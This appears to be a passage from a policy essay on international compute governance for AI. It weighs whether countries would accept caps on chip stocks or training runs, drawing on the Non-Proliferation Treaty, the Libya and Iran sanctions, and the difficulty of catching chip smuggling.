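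*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that the UN's advisory body on AI called for "federated access" to computing power, meaning that countries would share it. It also quotes France's AI commission as saying that President Biden's executive order on AI would reinforce American dominance by slowing the development of AI elsewhere. Bernabei and colleagues expect France, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates to be reluctant to join an American-led regime that restricts their own industries. South Korea's reluctance would be awkward for a coalition because it is also a supplier state.

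Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins mapped where the big cloud companies keep their AI chips. They distinguish a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A government in the Compute Desert has no data centers to inspect, so it can do little to enforce a compute limit and has little to bargain with.

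These demands conflict more with a cap on national chip stocks than with a cap on training runs. A country that wants 20,000 H100s for its hospitals and universities would need almost four years to reach 10^27 FLOP with them. A high ceiling on training runs would not restrict it for now, but a tight cap on its stock might leave the hospitals without enough chips. However, refusing to trade limits stocks directly, so suppliers would have to show that a buyer's chips were doing permitted work before they could safely allow it a large stock.

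### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known attempt to make an unequal rule acceptable. It recognizes the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and every other member promises not to acquire one. In return, members may use nuclear energy peacefully and share in the technology, and all promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

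Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India never did, and for decades it condemned the treaty as discriminatory. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier states refused it most nuclear trade. In 2008, under American pressure, they exempted India from their rules. India had built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, yet it received much of what members had been promised for forgoing them. A coalition enforcing compute limits would be similarly tempted to exempt any holdout that was useful against a rival.

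The five states still have their weapons, and other members have protested without leaving the treaty. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. Brazil has refused to accept the stricter inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced in the 1990s. Its stated reason is that the nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed, but it also has commercial reasons to keep inspectors away from its enrichment technology, so resentment may not be the whole explanation.

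A common ceiling on training runs would be more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would have no permanent class of exempt states. But American companies would still own most of the world's chips and could run permitted models on a larger scale than anyone else. A right to peaceful use would also be harder to grant than under the treaty. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, but a chip used to analyze hospital scans can often help train a forbidden model the same day. The closest equivalent to reactor fuel is probably monitored computing power that countries rent from abroad.

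### Whether disapproval costs cooperation

Sanctions on Libya are a good test of whether legitimacy matters in practice, because they had the full legal authority of the UN Security Council. In 1992 the Council banned flights to and from Libya until it surrendered two men accused of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya offered a trial in a neutral country, which many governments thought reasonable, but the United States and Britain refused. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban that September unless the two countries agreed to such a trial. In August the two countries accepted a trial in the Netherlands. African governments had other grievances, including the cost of the sanctions, but they gave the fairness of the trial as their reason.

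Iran is the best example of trade restrictions working even though allied governments opposed them. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions that also threatened foreign companies. European governments objected, forbade their companies to comply, and set up a channel for payments to Iran. The oil company Total and the maker of Peugeot cars left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers. The payment channel completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

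Countries can comply with rules they don't approve of when they depend on the country imposing them, and chips create a great deal of dependence. In July 2025, after reports that Washington might restrict chip sales to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require permits for exporting American AI chips.

But the European companies only had to stop doing something, and they were large firms that American officials could easily watch. Small Chinese refineries with little business in the United States kept buying most of Iran's oil. Chip smugglers work through similar companies, which have no American business to lose. To catch them, supplier countries need customs officers who inspect shipments, registries that show who owns a company, and prosecutors who bring cases. A resentful government can issue the permits that Washington wants but do very little of this enforcement.

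Smugglers also go where enforcement is weakest. Suppose, with invented figures, that equal shares of the diverted chips pass through ten countries, and that officials catch 60 percent of them where the local government helps and 20 percent where it doesn't. If three of the ten governments stop helping, the overall rate falls from 60 to 48 percent. If smugglers then route all the chips through those three countries, it falls to 20 percent, the same as if none of the ten governments helped.

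Legitimacy thus matters more for finding chips that have already evaded controls than for denying chips to a large, visible company. Dependence on American chips can also substitute for legitimacy only while it lasts. Harithas expects capped countries to accept American terms only while complying is less burdensome than switching suppliers, and Huawei may have chips to spare for export around 2030.
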